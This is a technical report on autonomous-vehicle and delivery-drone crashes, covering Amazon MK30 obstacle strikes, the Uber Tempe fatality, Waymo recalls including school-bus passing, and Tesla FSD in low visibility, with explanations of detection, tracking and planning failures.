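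The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the height of the raised crane at 197.3 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared the crane by less than 3 feet. The operator estimated that the impacts happened lower, at 150 to 165 feet, which does not match the first drone's last recorded height. The narrative does not resolve this discrepancy.

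The first drone's track shows no attempt to avoid the crane. It kept flying east at about 200 feet until the data stopped. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, that would have been about a second and a half before impact. The second drone dropped from 200 feet to 60 feet in its last four seconds. It had probably already struck the boom and was falling, because it was flying east and its data end east of the crane. FLYING, however, considers it unclear whether the drone dropped before or after hitting the crane.

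The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule suspending launches along a route after an unexplained loss of contact would have prevented the second collision, even without an obstacle sensor. The narrative does not explain why the launch went ahead. In its comments on the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for drones, which a later section covers, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

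The NTSB lists no injuries from the crashes or the battery fires, though Gizmodo reported that one person needed to be checked for smoke inhalation. Gizmodo also repeated early reports that the drones were returning to the warehouse, but the flight data show that each crashed less than two minutes after leaving.

*Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* (Particle.news) reports that Amazon resumed flights after an internal review found no system faults. The company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If nothing malfunctioned, the requirements were probably inadequate, because two drones that met them flew into a large crane in good visibility.

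As of August 2026, the NTSB's factual reports gave no probable cause and mentioned no machine-learning component. Amazon says the MK30 uses machine learning to identify obstacles, so a learned detector may well have had the crane in view. It is unknown whether the detector missed the boom, recognised it too late or was not in use at that point in the flight.

### Detect-and-avoid

A delivery drone has no pilot on board to spot obstacles and steer around them, so it needs detect-and-avoid, the ability to find an object, work out whether the drone will hit it and change course in time. The time available is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. At 73 mph, or about 33 metres per second, a drone that first detects a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead has about three seconds before it hits it. Even if the drone could brake at half the acceleration of gravity, it would need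 about 108 metres to stop, so it would have to turn or climb.

A drone gets less warning of thin objects. If a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.8 milliradians. A cable one centimetre thick spans only 0.5 milliradians at 20 metres, which is less than one pixel, and about an eighth of a pixel at 100 metres. Lidar can miss the cable altogether, because beams 0.2 degrees apart are seven centimetres apart at 20 metres and the cable can lie between them.

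Measuring the distance to a cable is also difficult. With two cameras side by side, software calculates distance by matching a point in one image with the same point in the other. Every point along a plain horizontal cable looks alike, so the software may be unable to tell which points match.

The one advantage of a learned detector here is that it can learn to pick out a cable less than a pixel wide, which may still appear as a faint line hundreds of pixels long. It needs training images of cables against sky, leaves and brickwork, and engineers have to decide how sensitive to make it. A very sensitive detector will also react to branches and roof edges, so the drone will abandon deliveries for no reason.

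A map, or a scan made from a roof in the morning, cannot show a boom that a crew raises afterwards. The MK30 can avoid a clothesline that satellite images did not show, but only if its own sensors detect it.

Stationary obstacles such as cranes pose a different problem, because much detect-and-avoid work aims to keep drones away from other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, but cranes don't. Some radars also separate aircraft from the landscape by discarding echoes from anything that isn't moving over the ground, which can remove a crane along with the buildings behind it. It is not publicly known whether the MK30's sensors work this way.

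### Strikes in Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods

DroneXL (2025) describes video of the Waco cable strike of 18 November 2025, in which the cable catches one of the climbing MK30's six propellers and the drone cuts through the cable. The motors then stop, and the drone comes down with its propellers turning slightly. In Air Freight News' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas*, Amazon calls this a "Safe Contingent Landing", performed as designed. With its motors off, however, the drone would have had little ability to steer towards the clear spot that an MK30 is meant to look for when it lands early.

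The FAA's inquiry, the only federal one, was open in late November 2025. In its statement at the time, the agency did not attribute the strike to a learned component. The cable may have been too thin for the sensors to register, the software may have failed to recognise it, or no sensor may have been covering that part of the drone's path.

Almost the same accident happened a year later. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and got tangled in power lines. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone. Amazon said no one was injured.

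Early reports differed on what the drone had hit. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) mentioned power lines, whereas *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed and Schwartz, 2026) named the fibre-optic cable. Both fit The Machine Record's account, in which the drone hit the cable first and the power lines on the way down.

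*Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the customer, who saw the collision coming: "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire." The drone had reached that position without hitting the cable, so it had either moved sideways below it or passed very close to it on the way down. A drone that climbs along the same path it descended has less need to detect a cable overhead, provided it holds its position accurately.

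The MK30 can detect at least some objects above it. The NTSB found that an MK30 had detected another drone flying overhead in the February 2025 landing test, which a later section covers. A cable is much thinner than a drone, so that test does not show whether the MK30 could have detected one.

The FAA announced its investigation of the Huntington Woods crash on 23 November, according to CNBC text quoted in *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes on House* (LampLighter, 2026). The NTSB was still gathering information in late November. It is not known whether a learned component failed, or whether Amazon changed the MK30's climb or its cable detection after Waco. If it did, the change did not prevent this strike.

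An MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, in February 2026. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reports minor property damage and an internal investigation by Amazon. The building was neither thin like a cable nor new like a recently raised crane, so the explanations that fit those obstacles do not fit this crash. The drone may have miscalculated its position, lost control or failed to detect the wall. It is not established what caused the crash or whether a learned component played a role.

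### Earlier test crashes and delivery volumes

Amazon's earlier crashes were mostly in testing, and none of the reported causes suggests a fault in learned software. DroneDJ counts five crashes in 2021, one of which started a fire that spread over acres, and at least four in 2022. A battery failed and caught fire in November 2023. In September 2024, two MK30s collided in mid-air while Amazon was simulating a motor failure, which DroneDJ attributes to operator error. Amazon argues that it flies test drones to their limits to find faults before customers are involved. That is a reasonable defence of crashes on a closed range, but it does not cover the incidents in Tolleson, Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods, which all happened in commercial service.

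The crashes described here all involved Amazon drones, but they don't show whether Amazon is more dangerous than its competitors, which include smaller operators such as Manna and Flytrex. That comparison would require comparable crash and flight totals for each company, because delivery volumes differ greatly. FLYING reported in November 2025 that Wing and Zipline, which both deliver for Walmart, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide. Amazon was aiming for 500 million deliveries a year by 2030.

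At those volumes, even a rare fault happens regularly. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights has about a 5% chance of appearing in 5,000 test flights. It would occur about 20 times in 2 million deliveries, and about 5,000 times a year if Amazon reached its target.

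## Self-driving cars: recognising and tracking objects

A self-driving car has to identify each object around it, estimate its speed and predict where it is likely to go next. It needs to do this because it shares the road with moving people and vehicles, whereas most of the obstacles that delivery drones hit were stationary.

### From detections to tracked objects

One sensor reading shows where things are at a single instant. Detection locates each object in that reading and estimates its size. Classification labels the object as, for example, a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. The same neural network often does both steps. Association then matches each detection to an object from the previous reading. A series of matched detections is called a track, and the software uses it to estimate the object's speed and likely path.

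Suppose a car takes ten readings a second and a woman is walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second. She moves 14 centimetres between readings. If the software detects something close to her predicted position, it adds that detection to her track. If it doesn't, it can keep the track briefly or delete it and start a new one when something reappears.

Starting again is costly, because a new track has no reliable speed. If each measured position is off by about 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two successive positions has a typical error of

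√2 × 0.1 m ÷ 0.1 s ≈ 1.4 m/s,

which is as large as her walking speed. A straight line fitted through eleven positions over a full second cuts the error to about 0.1 m/s. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, and someone crossing the road has almost none in that direction.

Each step depends on the one before. If the detector misses an object, there is nothing to classify, and if the software matches an object to the wrong earlier detection, it calculates the wrong speed. A wrong label can also lead to a wrong predicted path, because the software may predict that a car will follow its lane and a pedestrian will cross it. Engineers commonly train neural networks for detection and classification and write the tracking code by hand, although some newer designs use trained networks for tracking too.

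### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras, and one operator supervised it from the driver's seat. Uber no longer develops the system, but the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) provides an unusually detailed public record of the crash.

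| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label and events | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects a new object, "other" | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle; track history lost | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
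| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle; track history lost | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other"; the car plans to steer round her | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle; emergency recognised, braking held back | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Alarm sounds; the system plans a gentle slowdown | In the car's lane |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the wheel | – |

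The car lost a little speed in the last 1.5 seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of her.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to track her, it predicted that anything labelled a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. It therefore alternated between wrongly predicting that she was standing still and that she was travelling along the road. Whatever her label, a straight line through her recorded positions would have led into the car's lane.

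The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and even the correct label might not have been enough for it to predict her path across the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing. It could also predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if the pedestrian's label stayed the same from one reading to the next.

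Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered people doing so. Uber trained its operators to handle this hazard but did not include it in the software's assumptions, so this was a missing requirement.

#### The delay before braking and the disabled Volvo system

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently without need. After the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the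 force of the impact.

The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the emergency began. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph. Neither would have stopped the car in time, since even full braking from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds. The delay made the crash worse, but the best chance of preventing it was lost earlier, while the tracker kept restarting.

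The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car's own braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk, but a track test by Thatcham Research, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also ended with no impact or a much slower one.

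#### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

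The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. People are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, so a single unsupervised operator was a weak safeguard.

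#### What was learned and what was hand-written

The NTSB mentioned machine learning only in general terms and did not identify which parts of Uber's system were learned. The classifier was probably learned, since that was already standard practice, and a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is the kind of unusual input that makes a trained network's label change. Unstable labels are a normal fault in classifiers, but hand-written rules in this car discarded the object's track when its label changed. The report presents this as a design choice, along with the assumption that pedestrians cross at crossings, the delay in braking, and the decision to switch off Volvo's system.

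Uber changed those rules after the crash. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed this case, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew which situation it had to handle.

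### Waymo's collisions with chains, gates and a telephone pole

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo. The agency's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed 31 incidents and noted that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more that occurred between February and December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

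Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, although it had finished installing the correction the previous December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded. The first would be a failure of perception and the second could be a failure of planning, but Waymo left the form's cause field blank. It wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rate. The last collision, on 11 December 2024, happened after Waymo had released the new software but before every car had it, and the report does not establish which version that car was running.

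A chain across a driveway is hard to detect for the same reasons as the cables that drones hit. A gate is larger, but it may be open when Waymo maps the street and shut when a car arrives. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how Waymo dealt with gated property and with barriers that people move after mapping. It also asked about normally stationary objects that the car detects as moving, such as things on a trailer. In one of the 31 incidents, a Waymo car repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree.

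A detector can also find an object that the rest of the system then ignores. This seems to have happened on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden telephone pole, at 8 mph according to Gizmodo. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only if all of these were true:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
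- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else nearby would make the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, which would let a car drive over a paper bag but not a kerb. If so, the system had detected the pole but misjudged the harm hitting it would do. Waymo has not said whether a neural network produced the score, or whether a learned component was at fault in the chain and gate collisions.

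*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary published soon after the recall, raises the question of how the wrong score could have passed peer review, simulation and road tests. It suggests that part of the answer is that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble. Waymo's conditions support this. In most tests the pole would have been out of the car's path, or the map or another object would have kept the car away, so the wrong score would have had no visible effect. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The software had to improve too because the map correction protects cars only where the mapping is right.

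NHTSA closed its inquiry in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives the final count as 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury.

Recognition problems have continued with other objects. In spring 2026, Waymo cars entered closed stretches of freeway after driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between cones near San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to the cars giving other hazards the wrong priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The wording again leaves unclear whether perception or planning failed.

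### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Low sun, fog or dust can hide a car or pedestrian from a camera. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) depends on cameras alone, as NHTSA notes in a passage quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to take over when the cameras can't see enough.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in low visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports that the inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). By then it covered nine crashes and 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having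 to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA thinks Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA alleges a defect in FSD's degradation detector, the software that should warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. The agency alleges that the detector failed to recognise poor visibility and give a proper warning. The drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that Tesla's update for poor visibility might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

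The degradation detector is almost certainly a learned model, because NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets behind two versions of it, and hand-written code would have no training set. NHTSA also asks how many examples show fog, glare or dust, and how often each version gave a false alarm or missed a real problem. The request is stronger evidence of a learned component than anything in Waymo's recall reports, but NHTSA has not established that the training caused the crashes.

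The letter also asks Tesla whether 15 claims are accurate, including Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond. As of July, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor sought a recall.

### Rare objects, changed conditions and overconfident outputs

A network may not have learned to recognise rare objects, such as a chain across a driveway, or familiar objects in changed conditions, such as a pedestrian against a low sun. Low confidence scores in these cases could alert the rest of the system, but many networks still produce high scores because of how they calculate confidence.

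A typical classifier gives each possible label a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*(label) = e^*z*(label) ÷ sum of e^*z* over all labels.

Suppose the network gives an object scores of 4 for vehicle, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for bicycle. It reports a vehicle with 94% confidence. Now suppose another object resembles none of the three and gets scores of −4, −7 and −8. The network still reports a vehicle with 94% confidence, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities uses only the differences between the scores. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so they cannot show that the object is none of these.

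One remedy is to check the overall level of the scores before the conversion. The logarithm of the sum in the formula is about 4.1 in the first case and −3.9 in the second, so a threshold between the two would flag the second object as unfamiliar. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low scores, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

False alarms are another difficulty. A detector might flag 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flag only 1% of familiar ones. If one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million objects. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable and might cause rear-end collisions. Uber introduced its one-second delay in response to the same kind of problem.

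Engineers can also add an "other" label, or a detector that reports whether something occupies a space without identifying it. The Tempe car had an "other" label and correctly applied it when it could not classify Herzberg, but the software then assumed that any object with that label was standing still. Recognising that an object is unfamiliar helps only if the car tracks its movement and keeps a safe distance until the object is identified.

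### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive by sight and that using one kind of sensor avoids conflicting readings from two. Cameras are also cheap, so a maker can put them in millions of cars and collect more rare scenes for training. Tesla says that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that this prepares FSD for strange situations "no matter how rare". The nine crashes weaken that argument, because glare and fog are common and training cannot restore detail that the camera never captured.

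The Tempe record gives some support to both sides. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before. At 44 mph, a car travels about 70 metres in those extra 3.6 seconds. The NTSB cautions that a person at the scene could have seen much better than the video suggests, and today's cameras may also do better. But the software wasted the radar's earlier warning by merging the sensors' data poorly. When lidar detected her after radar had, the software treated her as a new object and lost the radar's estimate of her speed.

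Combining cameras, lidar and radar also helps because they fail for different reasons, as with a drone's landing sensors. If fog reduces an object's contrast to 2% at 100 metres, an object at 50 metres keeps about 14%, which may be too little for a camera. Fog also weakens lidar, whose light has to cross it twice, so only about 2% of the normal signal returns from 50 metres. Radar waves a few millimetres long pass the tiny droplets almost unaffected, but they give only a coarse picture of an object's shape. Low sun affects lidar much less than it does a camera, because lidar supplies its own light and can filter out most other wavelengths.

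Some people at Tesla seem to have accepted some of this. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an Electrek story, says that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It also says that Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but maintained that no existing radar was good enough. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

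Crash records can't settle the dispute over whether self-driving cars need radar and lidar as well as cameras. Waymo's cars had all three when they hit chains and a telephone pole, so extra sensors do not guarantee recognition. Tesla's crashes involved a different kind of software and a driver who was supposed to be supervising. A fair comparison would test the same car in the same fog and glare, with and without radar and lidar, and count the objects it missed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar data, including the greatest distance at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any tests from before and after the 2021 change.

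On present evidence, lidar and radar give a car more chances to detect something that a camera misses. A camera-only car might still be safe if it slowed down or stopped when it could not see. It would have to recognise that its view was poor, and NHTSA suspects that this function fails in Tesla's cars.

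## Self-driving cars: predicting other road users and choosing what to do

A self-driving car has to recognise what is around it, then predict what each road user will do and choose its response. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes because of errors at the last two steps. In several of these incidents, the car had detected the bus or the water and already slowed down.

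### How a planner weighs one priority against another

In a common design, planning software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. It adds up each path's penalties for collision risk, traffic violations, harsh braking and delay, then picks the path with the lowest total. The total must include delay because a car that minimised only risk would never set off, and a stationary car can block an ambulance or a bus.

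The costs depend on what other road users are about to do, which the planner cannot know. Prediction software therefore supplies several possible futures with a probability for each, and the planner averages over them:

expected cost of a path = Σ (probability of a future × cost of the path in that future).

A wrong probability can change which path the planner chooses even if every penalty stays the same. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus that is letting children off. US states generally require drivers to stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side, is out. In this invented example, the planner assigns penalties of 2 for the delay, 20 for blocking a bus whose driver wants to move, and 10 for passing a bus with its lights flashing.

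| Predicted chance that the car is blocking the bus | Option | Delay | Blocking | Passing the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | Wait | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5% (correct) | Drive on | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% (wrong) | Wait | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% (wrong) | Drive on | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the correct prediction the car waits, and with the wrong one it drives on. The choice flips when the predicted chance passes 40%.

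Engineers could improve the prediction or change the penalties. If the penalty for passing the bus were more than 22, the car would wait even if it were certain to be in the way. They could also make the law a hard constraint and discard every path that breaks it before comparing penalties. A hard constraint protects against bad predictions, but it can leave the car with no permitted path, for example behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line. Designers therefore often rank the rules, so that the higher one applies when two conflict.

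Waymo's software may not contain a list of penalties like this, because its trajectory model can learn preferences from training data without anyone writing them down as numbers.

### A towed truck and a bending bus

Two crashes in 2023 were failures of prediction alone. On 11 December, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

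Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck stayed pointed in different directions. Vehicles normally travel the way they face, so a prediction based on the pickup's heading would have shown it moving out of the car's path. Waymo updated its fleet's software within about a month and issued its first recall in February 2024, covering the software of 444 vehicles.

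On 23 March 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car and then slowed down. Cruise's software had earlier detected both sections of the bus and modelled them as connected, with the rear following the front. When the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one, the software kept predicting the front section's movement. It reacted to that prediction instead of to the rear section, which the car could still detect, so the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

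In both cases the car had detected the object it hit. A backup check that ignored predictions and braked whenever the measured gap to the nearest surface was closing too fast might have prevented the Cruise crash or made it less severe. Such a check also brakes for vehicles about to move away, so engineers have to limit how often it acts. Neither company disclosed whether its faulty predictor was a learned component.

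### Waymo and the school buses

#### A software release that changed predictions

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it was in wide use. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

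This was a regression. The rule about keeping out of the way was old, and by Waymo's account it had not caused this behaviour until the predictions it relied on changed. An engineer who reviewed only that rule would have found nothing new.

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a much more complex manoeuvre by a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same day. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the whole of its left side. It passed close to the crossing arm at the front, the stop arm and children who were getting off.

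*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the Atlanta car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from where it was. This is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm is on the far side of the bus from the side street, but less convincing for the end, when the car drove past the arm. If Waymo is right, the failure was at least partly one of perception, and better prediction of what the bus would do might not have helped.

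On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Atlanta incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

#### The fix and the recall

Most of the other known incidents come from Austin, Texas, where automated cameras on school buses record passing vehicles. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter in which the school district's lawyer describes a Waymo car passing a bus "while the student was still in the road". The district counted 19 violations by late November and wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

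Waymo kept its cars on the road. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief, who said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

By then Waymo had changed the software. Its engineers had noticed a rise in such events during October and traced the fault. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix before the next regular update, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo announced on 5 December that it would file a recall, but said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient. The recall, filed five days later, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

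With the new software, the car no longer prioritises moving out of a bus's way over staying still for it. In the example above, this corresponds to raising the penalty for passing the bus. Waymo mentioned unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, but did not tell NHTSA that it had also corrected the predictions. Changing the ranking makes sense even if the predictions have improved, because the car will still sometimes misjudge what a bus driver intends.

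Waymo says that a separate layer of its software checks each proposed trajectory against traffic law. If that layer was already in use in autumn 2025, it failed to stop cars from passing buses that the law required them to wait for. Waymo does not mention the layer in the recall report.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, whereas Austin alone had documented 19 violations. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the same fault may explain all 19, but some may have had other causes that the November software was not designed to correct.

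#### Violations after the fix

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district to reassure it about the updates. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

Later incidents are harder to excuse. Education Week (2026) describes one on 19 December in which a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross to a school bus with its stop arm out. By mid-January the district had counted about two dozen incidents, and the NTSB opened its own investigation.

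The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children on a street with two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

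The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. There was no collision.

The car had stopped correctly and moved only after the agent's answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved because its software concluded that it was blocking the bus, so changing how the software ranks its priorities would probably not have prevented this violation. The agent's mistake was the immediate cause, but Waymo had also designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to release the car. Waymo could instead require the car to wait until it no longer detects flashing lights, but the car might then sit for a long time in front of an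 empty bus whose driver had left the lights on. A later section covers the general limits of remote assistance.

The prompt also suggests the car's software was uncertain whether the bus's signals were active. Waymo has been testing with Austin's buses to learn more about the lighting patterns of their stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). If the patterns vary enough for the software to misread them, some of the Austin incidents may have begun with a perception failure.

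That article's headline goes further than the NTSB has. The agency described the agent's wrong answer in a preliminary account, but as of September 2026 it had not determined a probable cause or published a final report.

In a letter of 3 December 2025, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the car or a remote agent used to decide whether the car could proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the screen its agents use. The wording of a prompt matters because an agent may have only seconds to answer it. The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" alone does not show which question the agent was answering.

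Another violation, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for pupils with special needs, and one more followed on 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the NTSB added the March incident to its investigation.

#### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. That is nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

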